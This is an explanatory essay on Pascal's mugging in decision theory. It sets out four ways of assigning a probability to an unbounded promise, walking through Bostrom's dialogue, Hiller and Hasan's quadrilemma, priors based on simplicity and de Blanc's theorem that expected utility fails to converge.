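# Pascal's mugging: four ways to assign a probability to an unbounded promise, and what each costs

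## Pascal's mugging and the four options

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when you do not know what will happen. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward for it tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying. Yet the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty apparently implies that you should pay, because a tiny chance of a vast reward can outweigh a small, certain loss. Few people think paying is sensible, and philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is wrong and, if so, where.

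The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so that person should bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and infinite or unbounded value is one of four major challenges to it.

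Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In his version, a stranger who claims to have magic powers threatens to simulate and kill an astronomically large number of people unless you pay five dollars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold the story with a promise instead of a threat.

The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that you should wager on God because any positive chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost. A defender of expected utility theory has a quick reply to the Wager. As Hájek and Jackson point out, the classical versions of the theory do not allow infinite utilities, so the Wager falls outside its scope. That reply is no use against the mugger, whose rewards are all finite. He needs only an unbounded utility scale, meaning one with no upper limit, so that for every outcome there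 is a better one by any amount you like. (The whole numbers are like this: each is finite, and there is no largest.)

### Bostrom's dialogue

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a conversation in a dark alley between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Unable to threaten Pascal, the mugger offers to bring him double the wallet's value tomorrow if he hands it over now. When Pascal declines, the mugger raises the offer to ten times the value. Pascal declines again, and puts the chance that the mugger would keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value. At those odds, Pascal's expected return would be twice the value of his wallet.

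Pascal is not persuaded. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would deliver a promised 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000, and doubts that he even has that much money.

This is a good answer, and in the rest of the dialogue the mugger works his way around it. He starts by switching from money to utility, which Pascal measures in happy days of life. Pascal counts 2,000 days as exactly twice as good as 1,000 and accepts no upper limit. The contents of his wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 util. Pascal also rejects risk aversion and temporal discounting, which means counting later goods for less. The mugger says he does not strictly need these last two concessions, though they make things easier. But discounting could spoil an offer of extra days, because if each day counted for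 a fixed fraction less than the day before, even an endless run of happy days would add up to a finite total.

Next the mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic powers that can grant any finite amount of utility, so it no longer matters how much money he has. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) that the mugger has these powers. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), which implies that he thinks a mugger with these powers would have about a one in ten chance of keeping his promise.

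The rest is multiplication. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1 util in expectation, exactly the price of the wallet. The mugger, feeling generous, offers 1,000 quadrillion instead, which is 10¹⁸ days or roughly 2.7 quadrillion years. The expected gain is now

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 utils

for a price of 1, a surplus of 99. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

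More scepticism would not have saved Pascal. If he had said 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days and produced the same surplus. Pascal loses because he has to name his number first. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply to Bostrom, compares the situation to a game in which two players each name a number, the higher number wins, and you have to go first. In a variant, you name n, your opponent names m, and your opponent wins if m times 1/n is greater than 1, which is the same as m being higher than n. Pascal has agreed to play this variant, with n = 10¹⁶ and m = 10¹⁸.

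What the mugger says also matters less than one might think. Hájek and Jackson ask the reader to pick a random person in a stadium crowd who has never spoken to the reader. There is some probability that this person would repay the gift of a wallet as lavishly as Bostrom's mugger promises to. If the calculation for paying the mugger is sound, a similar one seems to favour handing the stranger the wallet unasked. But the stranger might equally repay the gift with many days of misery, and Hájek and Jackson think it hard to see how the calculation comes out once every such possibility has a positive probability.

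### Which probability?

Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal lowers his odds as the promised sum rises. Later he assigns the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. He loses his wallet because of this second answer, which nothing in the story forces him to give.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the conversation from this point. Their Pascal refuses to state any odds before he hears the reward, because the mugger may then promise something less likely than those odds. After some haggling, the mugger settles for a function. For each number of days x, Pascal is to state the fulfilment probability, p(x), which is the probability that the mugger would deliver x days given that he has promised x days.

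The promise distribution, q(x), is a different thing: the probability, before the mugger has named a figure, that the figure will be x. Multiplying the two gives the unconditional probability that Pascal receives x days through a promise of x days. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal offers a concrete pair of functions:

p(x) = 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

q(x) = 1 / 2ˣ

On these functions, for example, the chance that the mugger will promise Pascal 20 extra days is about one in a million, and the chance that he would keep that promise if he made it is about one in a billion. So the chance that Pascal gains 20 days this way is about one in a quadrillion.

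These probabilities are easy to confuse, and confusing them changes the answer. Once the mugger has named x, q(x) no longer matters, and the offer is worth x × p(x). Pointing out that hardly anyone would promise him 10¹⁸ happy days doesn't help Pascal, because this man just has. If Pascal must decide before he hears the figure, he needs the sum of x × q(x) × p(x) over every possible x, which is the average of x × p(x) weighted by how likely each promise is.

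The mugger will name exactly one figure, so the values of q(x) must add up to 1, and q(x) must shrink towards zero as x grows. The values of p(x) don't have to add up to 1, because each is conditional on a different promise. Someone could consistently set p(x) at one half for every x. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 may therefore show that the unconditional chance of receiving x days shrinks towards zero, but a separate argument is needed to show that p(x) falls.

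Pascal could start from a prior, the probability that an agent gives a hypothesis before taking some evidence into account. Here the hypothesis is that there are people who can hand out quadrillions of happy days. The mugger's promise is evidence, and p(x) is the probability Pascal assigns after taking it into account. Hearing a particular figure can lower his confidence as well as raise it. Hiller and Hasan's mugger grants that it might make sense for Pascal to assign a lower probability after learning what the promise is.

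Pascal could set p(x) to zero. Then no finite reward would be large enough, since zero times anything finite is zero. The usual objection is that this violates the principle of regularity. Hájek and Jackson define a probability function as regular if it assigns 0 only to impossibilities, and they suggest calling such a function "open-minded". Hiller and Hasan's mugger appeals to this principle when he points out that his proposal is at least metaphysically possible.

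Regularity is contested. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom that might decay at exactly noon. The atom could decay at any of a continuum of instants, and the standard probability calculus assigns each instant probability 0, although decay at noon is possible. It seems a stretch to treat the mugger's honesty as a similar case, and his victim would still have to explain why the evidence warrants a probability of zero. But even an agent who fully accepts regularity concedes less than the mugger wants. Regularity requires only that p(x) be positive for each x, so p(x) can still approach zero as x grows, as 1/x does.

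### Hiller and Hasan's four options

By the middle of Hiller and Hasan's dialogue Pascal has tried four kinds of answer, and the mugger has had a retort to each. Pascal sums up his position as a "quadrilemma":

1. He can give a p(x) that never drops below some fixed number above zero, a floor. The mugger will then promise a reward so big that paying has the higher expected utility.
2. He can give a p(x) that starts low and falls in step with the reward, in proportion to 1/x. The mugger will then change the terms, so that the offer resembles the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected payoff, and Pascal should again pay.
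3. He can give a p(x) that falls exponentially faster than the reward grows, and change it in response to whatever the mugger or the mugger's Boss says next. This may keep the wallet safe, but Pascal concedes that it is "deeply ad hoc", since his only ground for choosing the function is that he does not want to pay.
4. He can refuse to give a function at all. He has no independent reason for refusing, and will start to wonder whether he can give probabilities for anything.

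Hiller and Hasan go on to argue that other possible muggers, who would reward Pascal for declining, cancel the offer, so they do not conclude that he must pay. Their quadrilemma describes his position before that reply is considered.

The "non-zero lower bound" in Hiller and Hasan's first option is a level below which the probability p(x) does not fall. Readers who know the proposal that utility is bounded may confuse the two, but all four options leave utilities unbounded. Capping utilities is a separate response, and it means giving up something Pascal told the mugger at the start.

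Once the mugger has made an offer, it is worth x × p(x). The options differ in how this product changes as x grows. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal proposes the functions used as examples for falling in step and falling faster.

| Option | Example of p(x) | x × p(x) as x grows |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 10⁻¹⁶ for every x | rises without limit |
| Falling in step | 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) | stays below one millionth |
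| Falling faster | 1 / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)) | shrinks to zero |
| No probability | none | undefined |

When p(x) falls at the same rate as the reward grows, the product stays below a constant, and whether Pascal should hand over his wallet depends on that constant. If p(x) were 5/x for large x, every large promise would be worth 5 utils, and Pascal should hand over a wallet worth 1. His own function keeps the product below a millionth of a util, so no single promise from a single mugger is worth taking. With the faster function, the product is already down to about 8 × 10⁻³⁵ utils at 100 days. Both results assume one mugger. If others join the offer, the reward in the product has to be the total payoff R, the utility the offer would bring if everyone involved delivered. Hiller and Hasan's mugger exploits this when he brings in his Boss.

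If Pascal assigns no probability to the mugger's promise, the expected utility of paying is undefined. It is then neither higher nor lower than the utility of keeping the wallet, so maximising expected utility recommends neither paying nor refusing.

The list also omits a case that the sorting covers, in which p(x) falls towards zero with no floor, but too slowly to keep x × p(x) bounded. To hold x × p(x) under a fixed ceiling, p(x) must stay below that ceiling divided by x. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification* expresses this as a rule that doubling the reward must at least halve the probability. Suppose Pascal halves his probability only when the reward quadruples, as with p(x) = 10⁻¹⁶/√x. This function has no positive lower bound, so it is not the first option as Hiller and Hasan word it, and it falls too slowly to be the second. The product is 10⁻¹⁶ × √x, which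 rises without limit. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger broke even at 10¹⁶ days. Now he has to promise 10³² days to break even and 10³⁶ to offer Pascal the same 100 utils, but he can make these larger promises just as easily.

A floor is therefore the extreme case of a function that falls too slowly, where it stops falling altogether. Yudkowsky's original worry applied to all functions that fall too slowly. He argued that if an agent's prior depends on how short a hypothesis's description is, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

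## A probability with a floor

Suppose that Pascal's fulfilment probability p(x) never drops below some fixed number e, however many days x the mugger promises. An offer of x days is worth x × p(x) utils to him, which is at least x × e. If the wallet is worth w, Pascal should therefore pay whenever

x > w / e

With Bostrom's numbers, w / e is the break-even figure of 10¹⁶ days. A smaller promise may also be enough, because p(x) can be well above its floor for modest rewards. But if the mugger knows e, he can find a promise that will work without knowing how p(x) behaves for those rewards.

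### How the question produces a floor

Bostrom's mugger gets his number by asking about "any promise" he might make, and "any" can be read in two ways. It could mean whichever promise he happens to make, in which case the right answer is the average of p(x) over all the promises he might make, weighted by q(x). An average of 10⁻¹⁶ can include individual values far below 10⁻¹⁶, so this reading sets no floor under p(x).

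It could also mean every promise. Pascal is then stating the probability that the man has the powers and would keep his word whatever he had promised. I'll call such a man a genuine Operator, after the title the mugger gives himself. A genuine Operator who promised 10¹⁸ days would deliver them. So p(10¹⁸) is at least 10⁻¹⁶, provided that hearing the figure doesn't make Pascal less confident that the man is a genuine Operator, a condition Bostrom's Pascal never examines.

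The forum post *Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification* describes the same slip in logical notation. It is true that for every probability P above zero, there is a reward X such that P × X exceeds the price. But the mugger needs a reward that is large enough given its own probability, and this follows only if P stays fixed as X grows. The post argues that P should be a function of X, and that some of the burden of proof is on the mugger.

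### Going second

Baumann makes the point with three games in a reply to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*. The first two, "The Very Simple Game" and "Still The Very Simple Game", are number-naming contests that few people would play if they had to go first. The third, "Looks Like A Tricky Game", has the structure of the mugging. You can keep some thing t, or hand it over and receive, with probability p, something of utility m. If you have to fix p before your opponent fixes m, he can pick any m larger than the value of t divided by p, which puts you in the same position as the player who goes first in the first game.

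In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal tries to avoid going first. He first objects that the mugger might promise him a round square chocolate cake, and the mugger agrees to promise only what is metaphysically possible. The mugger then offers to accept a range of probabilities. Pascal says that the top of his range is 1 in 10 quadrillion and the bottom is "infinitesimally above zero". The mugger has nothing to divide w by if the range runs all the way down towards zero, so he asks for a lower bound that is not zero. Pascal responds by asking for the largest reward the mugger can deliver. The mugger says that every reward is finite but there is no largest one. Pascal therefore refuses to go first, since "the person who goes second can always win".

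(Later in the dialogue the mugger complains that in almost 15 years nobody has objected to a non-zero lower bound. Baumann objected on the page after Bostrom's article ended.)

I think going second achieves less than the games suggest. In Baumann's games the players may name any number they like, whereas p(x) is supposed to be what Pascal believes. If his p(x) has a floor, it has one whether or not he tells the mugger where it is. If Pascal keeps quiet, the mugger has to guess the floor, but he can promise far more than he thinks he needs to. If he promises 10¹⁰⁰ days and Pascal's floor is 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal will work out that the offer is worth at least 10⁸⁴ utils.

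Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* uses a case that has this form from the start. A shifty man promises to cast a spell that will prevent the deaths of a quadrillion people in an alternate dimension, in exchange for some pocket change. Kaczmarek points out that his version, unlike Bostrom's, does not ask for a probability before the promise is made, and he still takes expected value theory to require payment. Whether it does depends on the probability one assigns after hearing the offer. So Baumann has explained how Bostrom's Pascal became committed to a fixed probability, but to justify refusing, Pascal also needs p(x) to fall as x grows.

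### Is a floor coherent?

Gwern Branwen's online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* tries to get rid of the floor by showing that nobody can have one. Suppose that the mugger might offer any whole number, and that each possible offer gets a probability above zero. Branwen thinks the obvious answers for the sum of these infinitely many probabilities are 1 and infinity, finds both ridiculous, and concludes that there can't be a minimum probability for every possible offer.

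A common minimum e would be a problem if the probabilities were those of receiving exactly 1 day, exactly 2 days, and so on. Those outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't total more than 1, and at most 1/e of them can be as large as e. If e were 10⁻¹⁶, no more than 10¹⁶ different amounts could reach the floor, and the rest would fall below it. All the probabilities could still be above zero without a common minimum, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1.

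But the mugger's floor is on p(x), whose values don't have to add up to 1. Suppose you will toss exactly one of infinitely many numbered fair coins. The probability of heads is ½ whichever coin you toss, so the overall chance of heads is also ½. Similarly, if p(x) is 10⁻¹⁶ for every x, the overall chance that the mugger keeps his promise is 10⁻¹⁶, whatever q(x) is. A floor on p(x) is therefore coherent, and Branwen's argument works only against a floor on the unconditional probabilities.

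The forum post *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* makes a better attempt. It starts with f(N), the prior probability that giving $1,000 to a stranger saves exactly N beings. If f(N) never rises as N grows, then f(N) is at most 1/N, because otherwise the probabilities for 1 through N would add up to more than 1. When a stranger asks for $1,000 to save N beings, the request multiplies f(N) by at most 1 divided by the probability of being asked. The post suggests that this factor might be less than 100 at a philosophy event. In Pascal's case, if there was a 1 in 100 chance that the mugger would name 10³⁰ days, then p(10³⁰) is at most 100 × 10⁻³⁰, or 10⁻²⁸, which is far below a floor of 10⁻¹⁶.

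The conclusion follows, but someone with a floor has a good reason to reject the premise that f(N) never rises. If there are genuine Operators, the amounts people receive from them will cluster at the amounts Operators like to promise. People say "10³⁰" much more often than "10³⁰ minus 7", so a believer in Operators should also think 10³⁰ the more probable amount to receive. The cap on the factor also rises without limit as N grows, because the chance of being asked for exactly N, like q(x), shrinks towards zero. A floor can fit under the cap if f(N) is allowed to peak where q(x) does.

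### What hearing the promise does

So Pascal may start with a probability that the mugger is a genuine Operator. What should he believe once he hears the figure? Bayes' theorem gives

P(genuine | x) = P(genuine) × P(x | genuine) / q(x)

Here P(x | genuine) is the probability that a genuine Operator would promise x, and q(x) is the probability that Pascal would hear the mugger promise x, whether or not the mugger is genuine. If muggers who aren't genuine never deliver anything, the left-hand side equals p(x).

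An example with only two possible promises shows how this works. Let the prior be 1 in 1,000, and let the mugger promise either 200 days or 50,000 days. Suppose that genuine Operators are mostly modest and liars mostly aren't:

| | 200 days | 50,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a genuine Operator promises this | 99% | 1% |
| Chance that a liar promises this | 10% | 90% |
| q(x) | about 10.1% | about 89.9% |
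| p(x) | about 1 in 102 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Value of the offer, x × p(x) | about 1.96 utils | about 0.56 utils |

If Pascal kept his prior of 1 in 1,000 after hearing an offer, he would value the large offer at 50 utils and the small one at 0.2, and would hand over a wallet worth 1 util only for the large one. After updating, he should hand it over only for the small one. The average of the two values of p(x), weighted by q(x), is still exactly 1 in 1,000, so his prior was right as an average, but he should not apply it to the particular promise he hears.

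With two promises there is still a floor, at 1 in 90,000. With infinitely many, there is a floor only if the ratio of P(x | genuine) to P(x | liar) also has one. Suppose that a genuine Operator is always at least a thousandth as likely as a liar to name any given figure. Then a prior of 10⁻¹⁶ can drop no lower than about 10⁻¹⁹, and the mugger can offset that drop by multiplying his promise by a thousand. But suppose that for large x liars name x with a probability proportional to 1/x² and genuine Operators with a probability proportional to 1/x³. The ratio is then proportional to 1/x, and so is p(x), which means there is no floor. The average of p(x) is still the same, because q(x) gives so little weight to the enormous promises.

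*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post that criticises Baumann, argues that the size of the promise is irrelevant. The mugger would use the same magic to produce any amount, so Pascal's belief should depend on whether the mugger has the magic, not on how much he promises. I think this is right about what an Operator could do, but it leaves open who is likely to say "1,000 quadrillion days", and whether liars favour larger figures more and more strongly as the figures grow. A liar can promise a large amount as easily as a small one, and he needs a promise large enough to outweigh the low probability Pascal gives it.

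A commenter on the post uses a card trick to argue for updating. Suppose you put the chance that the mugger will deliver on any promise at 10⁻³⁰, and he then promises to do an easy card trick. You would raise the chance to nearer 0.8. The poster answers that a card trick needs no magic, so it is little evidence about promises that do. That seems fair, and a floor is compatible with higher values for easy promises. A second commenter asks for a proof that the probability must fall in proportion to the promise. The first commenter replies that he knows of no reason for this apart from Pascal's mugging itself. So Bayes' theorem allows the floor to disappear, but showing that it does requires a further claim about liars and Operators.

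Hiller and Hasan apply the theorem differently. They think someone with enormous powers would be much less likely to bother mugging Pascal than someone without them. If so, the request for the wallet is evidence that the mugger lacks such powers, whereas Bostrom's mugger claimed that his word should count at least a little in his favour. This is plausible, but the argument depends on the attempt to get the wallet, not on the size of the reward. It therefore lowers p(x) by about the same factor for every x, so the floor is lower but still there.

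### Reasons for having a floor

The mugger's main argument is from regularity. As it stands, it contains the same quantifier mistake, because a positive probability for each x doesn't guarantee a positive minimum across all x.

A better argument applies regularity to the hypothesis that the mugger's powers are unlimited. Pascal might think that they have some unknown limit. The probability that they extend to x days falls as x grows, but it can't fall below the probability that they are unlimited. Unlimited power of this sort appears to be possible, and the mugger claims exactly this in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue. If regularity requires Pascal to give it a positive probability, and to allow some chance that such a being keeps all his promises, then he starts with a floor. He can still lose this floor when he hears the promise, in the way just described, because regularity doesn't prevent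 P(genuine | x) from shrinking towards zero.

Pascal can also give unlimited power a probability of zero. Another commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recommends this, and accepts that it conflicts with the maxim that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. This exception to regularity is narrow, because Pascal could still give a positive probability to every finite limit, however high, and could become confident of any of them if the mugger began to deliver. Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) that rationality doesn't require regularity at all. But extremely low probabilities have a drawback. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* points out that an agent who assigns them may have to go on disbelieving a mugger who has just made a giant silhouette of himself appear in the sky.

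A different argument starts from human fallibility. When Pascal says that the chance of magic powers is very low, Bostrom's mugger reminds him that "we are all fallible", and when Pascal settles on 1 in a quadrillion, the mugger remarks that Pascal must be very confident in his ability to tell liars from honest men. It seems doubtful that anyone is this reliable. But if Pascal is wrong about the mugger's character, it doesn't follow that he will receive 10¹⁸ happy days, because he could be wrong in many ways, and in most of them the mugger still can't deliver.

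The argument is harder to dismiss when the possible mistake concerns p(x) itself. Say Pascal is 99% confident that p(x) should fall quickly and 1% confident that it should never drop below 10⁻¹⁶. If he averages the two views, his own p(x) never drops below 10⁻¹⁸, so he ends up with a floor just by giving some weight to the view that he should have one. He might reply that an enormous promise should make him give the second view less weight, or that doubts about which probabilities are reasonable shouldn't be averaged in this way. I don't find either reply obviously right.

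*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend, Arnauld, who hopes that Pascal's fallibility will instead count in his favour. In the paper's simplest model, half of all muggers deserve a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of keeping their promise, half deserve 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell which is which. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises just enough to make the offer look worth 1.5 utils. If Pascal's estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, the promise is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which is worth only about 0.75 utils at the average probability, so he should plan to refuse. If his estimate is 10⁻²⁰, the promise is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth about 7,500 utils, so he should plan to pay. Pascal therefore refuses the muggers who seem more honest to him and pays those who seem less honest, which he admits is bizarre.

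Arnauld then considers models in which Pascal discounts his estimates more heavily, but the discount is always finite, so a large enough offer always overcomes it. Russell's muggers, like Bostrom's, set the reward after hearing the probability, so they can promise enough to offset Pascal's allowance for error.

The last argument for a floor comes from Hiller and Hasan's Pascal. He suggests that the mugger's story is about as likely as any other scenario that overturns the laws of nature and his basic experience. If all such scenarios are equally likely, p(x) should level off once the promise requires magic. Surprisingly, the mugger objects that some of these scenarios are conjunctions of others, and that the probability of two independent events both happening is the product of their probabilities. Pascal answers that the scenarios aren't independent, because if the laws of nature are broken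 in one way, they may well be broken in another. This makes the second breach more likely given the first, but both together are still less likely than the first alone unless the first guarantees the second. A stranger who has joined the conversation sides with the mugger on this point, and Pascal's claim that all the scenarios are equally likely fails.

That still doesn't settle whether p(x) levels off, because it isn't clear how many breaches a long reward involves. Suppose each happy day needs its own miracle, and each miracle has an independent one in a million chance of failing. The probability that they all succeed then falls exponentially with the number of days, and a promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth practically nothing. But if a single act of magic secures all the days at once, p(x) can stay level. To rule out a floor, Pascal would need to be certain that magic doesn't work this way,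 or think that a mugger who could do it would hardly ever promise so much.

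## Why priors based on simplicity fall too slowly

Pascal needs a reason, independent of the mugging, to give enormous promises less probability. Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more credible, seems to provide one. A world in which a stranger can hand out 10¹⁸ happy days looks much more complicated than one in which he is lying. Computer scientists have turned the razor into an exact rule for setting priors that gives more complicated hypotheses lower probabilities, but Yudkowsky's original worry was that these probabilities fall too slowly.

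### Measuring simplicity in bits

The rule treats a hypothesis as a computer program that outputs what the agent will observe. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives two examples in Python. A two-line loop can print zeros forever. Printing ten zeros and then ones forever takes a longer program, because it needs a counter to switch after the tenth zero. The first string is therefore simpler, although both are endless.

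If you type a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of typing one particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. The Solomonoff prior gives a string of observations the total chance of all the programs that output it. According to the introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the shortest programs contribute most of this total, so a string of complexity n has a prior of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million, and each further bit halves it.

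The number of bits a program takes depends on the programming language. Neth points out that in a strange enough language, ten zeros followed by ones would count as simpler than all zeros. But a program written for one language will run in another if you put a translator of some fixed length, c bits, in front of it. Switching languages can therefore lower a program's weight by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. The mugger can offset a fixed factor by promising more, so Pascal cannot escape by choosing a different language.

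### Short programs for vast numbers

In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky observed that this prior penalises the length of a program but not its running time or the memory it uses. To show how much a short program can produce, he used Knuth's up-arrow notation. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation:

3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. A few lines of code define all of these operations, and adding an arrow barely lengthens the program.

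A very short program can output an enormous number. According to bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), researchers established in July 2026 that the largest output of any 40-bit program that finishes in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, is about 10↑↑↑16. A Solomonoff prior based on that language would give the program a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Bostrom's Pascal gave a probability ten thousand times smaller to the mugger having his powers and using them to keep his word.

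A hypothesis about the mugger must specify the number he promises and describe the universe he comes from, his powers and his reasons for keeping his promise. Yudkowsky grants that this description takes many more bits than the English words suggest, but its length is the same whatever the mugger promises. If that length is C bits and K(x) is the complexity of the number x, the hypothesis that he will promise and deliver x days has a prior of about 2^−(C + K(x)).

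If x has no description shorter than its digits, this works well for Pascal. Each extra decimal digit costs about 3.3 bits, which divides the prior by ten, and it multiplies the reward by only ten. Trouble comes from numbers that have much shorter descriptions. Suppose that for each n there is an n-bit hypothesis on which Pascal receives 2^(2ⁿ) utils. It adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2^(2ⁿ), or 2^(2ⁿ − n), to his expected utility:

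| Length n | Prior | Reward in utils | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 2⁸ | 2⁵ = 32 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 2³² | 2²⁷, about 134 million |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰¹⁴, about 10³⁰⁵ |

Lengthening the description from 5 bits to 10 divides the prior by 32, but the reward grows from about four billion to a number with 309 digits. Each contribution to the expected value is larger than the one before, so the sum is not finite.

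In *Pascal's Muggle*, his 2013 follow-up, Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's numbers are too small to make this point. Even 10¹⁰⁰ lives would not be enough if the mugger's story took more than 332 bits to specify, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A story of about 60 bits would cancel Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days, and Yudkowsky was willing to give a random person less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. He wrote that outweighing an exponential penalty takes at least two exponentiations, so he used a googolplex, 10^(10¹⁰⁰), instead. To cancel that, the story would have to be more than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) bits long.

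This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because the reward can grow much faster than the length of its description. Even a number of the form 10ᵏ grows doubly exponentially in the number of digits needed to write k. Suppose the mugger's story took a million bits, for a penalty of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. He could promise 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ days, and the exponent would add only a few dozen bits. Bostrom's mugger could therefore have beaten the complexity penalty by using a larger exponent.

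Updating on the promise does not help Pascal either. For p(x) to have no floor, liars would have to favour enormous figures more and more strongly than genuine Operators do, and a simplicity prior rules this out. Any program that describes how a liar picks his figures can be extended with instructions for paying out whatever he promises. The longer program describes an Operator who names each figure exactly as often as that liar does. The added instructions have a fixed length, so the Operator's weight is a fixed fraction of the liar's, and hearing a particular figure does not change the ratio between them. Since every liar has a matching Operator, p(x) has a floor under this prior, even though the prior for delivering x days falls as x becomes more complex.

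Yudkowsky was thinking about an artificial agent. He supposed most people would dismiss the mugger without being able to say which rule they were following. An AI built on "some bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction" (no computer can calculate the full prior) would lack that instinct unless its designers built it in. Unless the far-fetched scenarios cancelled exactly, tiny differences between their probabilities would determine everything the AI did.

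By 2013 he was describing a problem that arises without a mugger. Unlikely scenarios in which an action affects 3↑↑4 people would outweigh all ordinary considerations in an agent's decisions, even less likely ones with 3↑↑5 people would outweigh those, and so on. The agent could still make sensible predictions, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so the long programs, with their tiny weights, hardly affect a prediction. There is no similar limit on how much utility a hypothesis can involve.

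### De Blanc's theorem

One of the people with whom Yudkowsky discussed the problem in 2006 was Peter de Blanc, who later proved a general version of it. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that takes an action, receives a perception, takes another action, and so on forever. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent compares policies by their expected utility. The proof needs three assumptions:

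1. The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce.
2. These probabilities have a computable lower bound. If you list all the programs in order, there is a function ρ(i), which a computer can calculate, such that environment number i has a probability of at least ρ(i), and ρ(i) is above zero.
3. Utility depends only on the sequence of perceptions, and it is "computably unbounded". This means that a program can sometimes look at the beginning of a sequence and guarantee that its utility is at least some number, and that these guaranteed numbers have no upper limit.

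The third assumption sounds technical, but any computable utility function with no upper limit satisfies it.

The proof starts with a computer that searches every possible beginning for one that guarantees at least m utils. The search eventually succeeds for any m, because the guarantees have no upper limit. Some of the checks may never finish, so the computer runs all of them a few steps at a time.

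Next, de Blanc defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, ignoring those that never finish. B(n) is related to the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time an idealised computer with n rules can run before halting. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) lists the busy beaver function's first five values as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and reports that the sixth exceeds 2↑↑↑5.

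For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) infinitely often. Suppose instead that B(n) exceeded f(n) only finitely often for some computable f. Then for some constant c, f(n) + c would be greater than B(n) for every n. The recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that some program computes its own position m in the list and outputs f(m) + c. Since B(m) is at least as large as the output of program m, B(m) would be at least f(m) + c, which is greater than B(m), a contradiction.

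De Blanc then turns each program that outputs a number into an environment. The environment first repeats everything the agent has seen so far. After that it supplies perceptions that guarantee at least as much utility as the number that the program outputs. The conversion is mechanical, so a computer can also calculate ρ for the new environment, and therefore 1/ρ. Since B outgrows every computable function, it outgrows this one, and infinitely many of the environments have a utility of at least 1/ρ. Their probability is at least ρ, so each of them contributes at least

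ρ × (1/ρ) = 1

to expected utility. The agent's past observations can't reduce this, because these environments predicted the observations with certainty, and so conditioning on them can only raise the environments' probability.

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 either goes to infinity or, if it also has large enough negative terms, has no value. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined. The environments in the proof ignore what the agent does, so the result holds for every policy, and paying the mugger and refusing him both have an infinite or undefined expected utility. Bostrom's Pascal could at least calculate a definite answer, though a bad one, whereas an agent that meets de Blanc's assumptions can't, even when there is no mugger.

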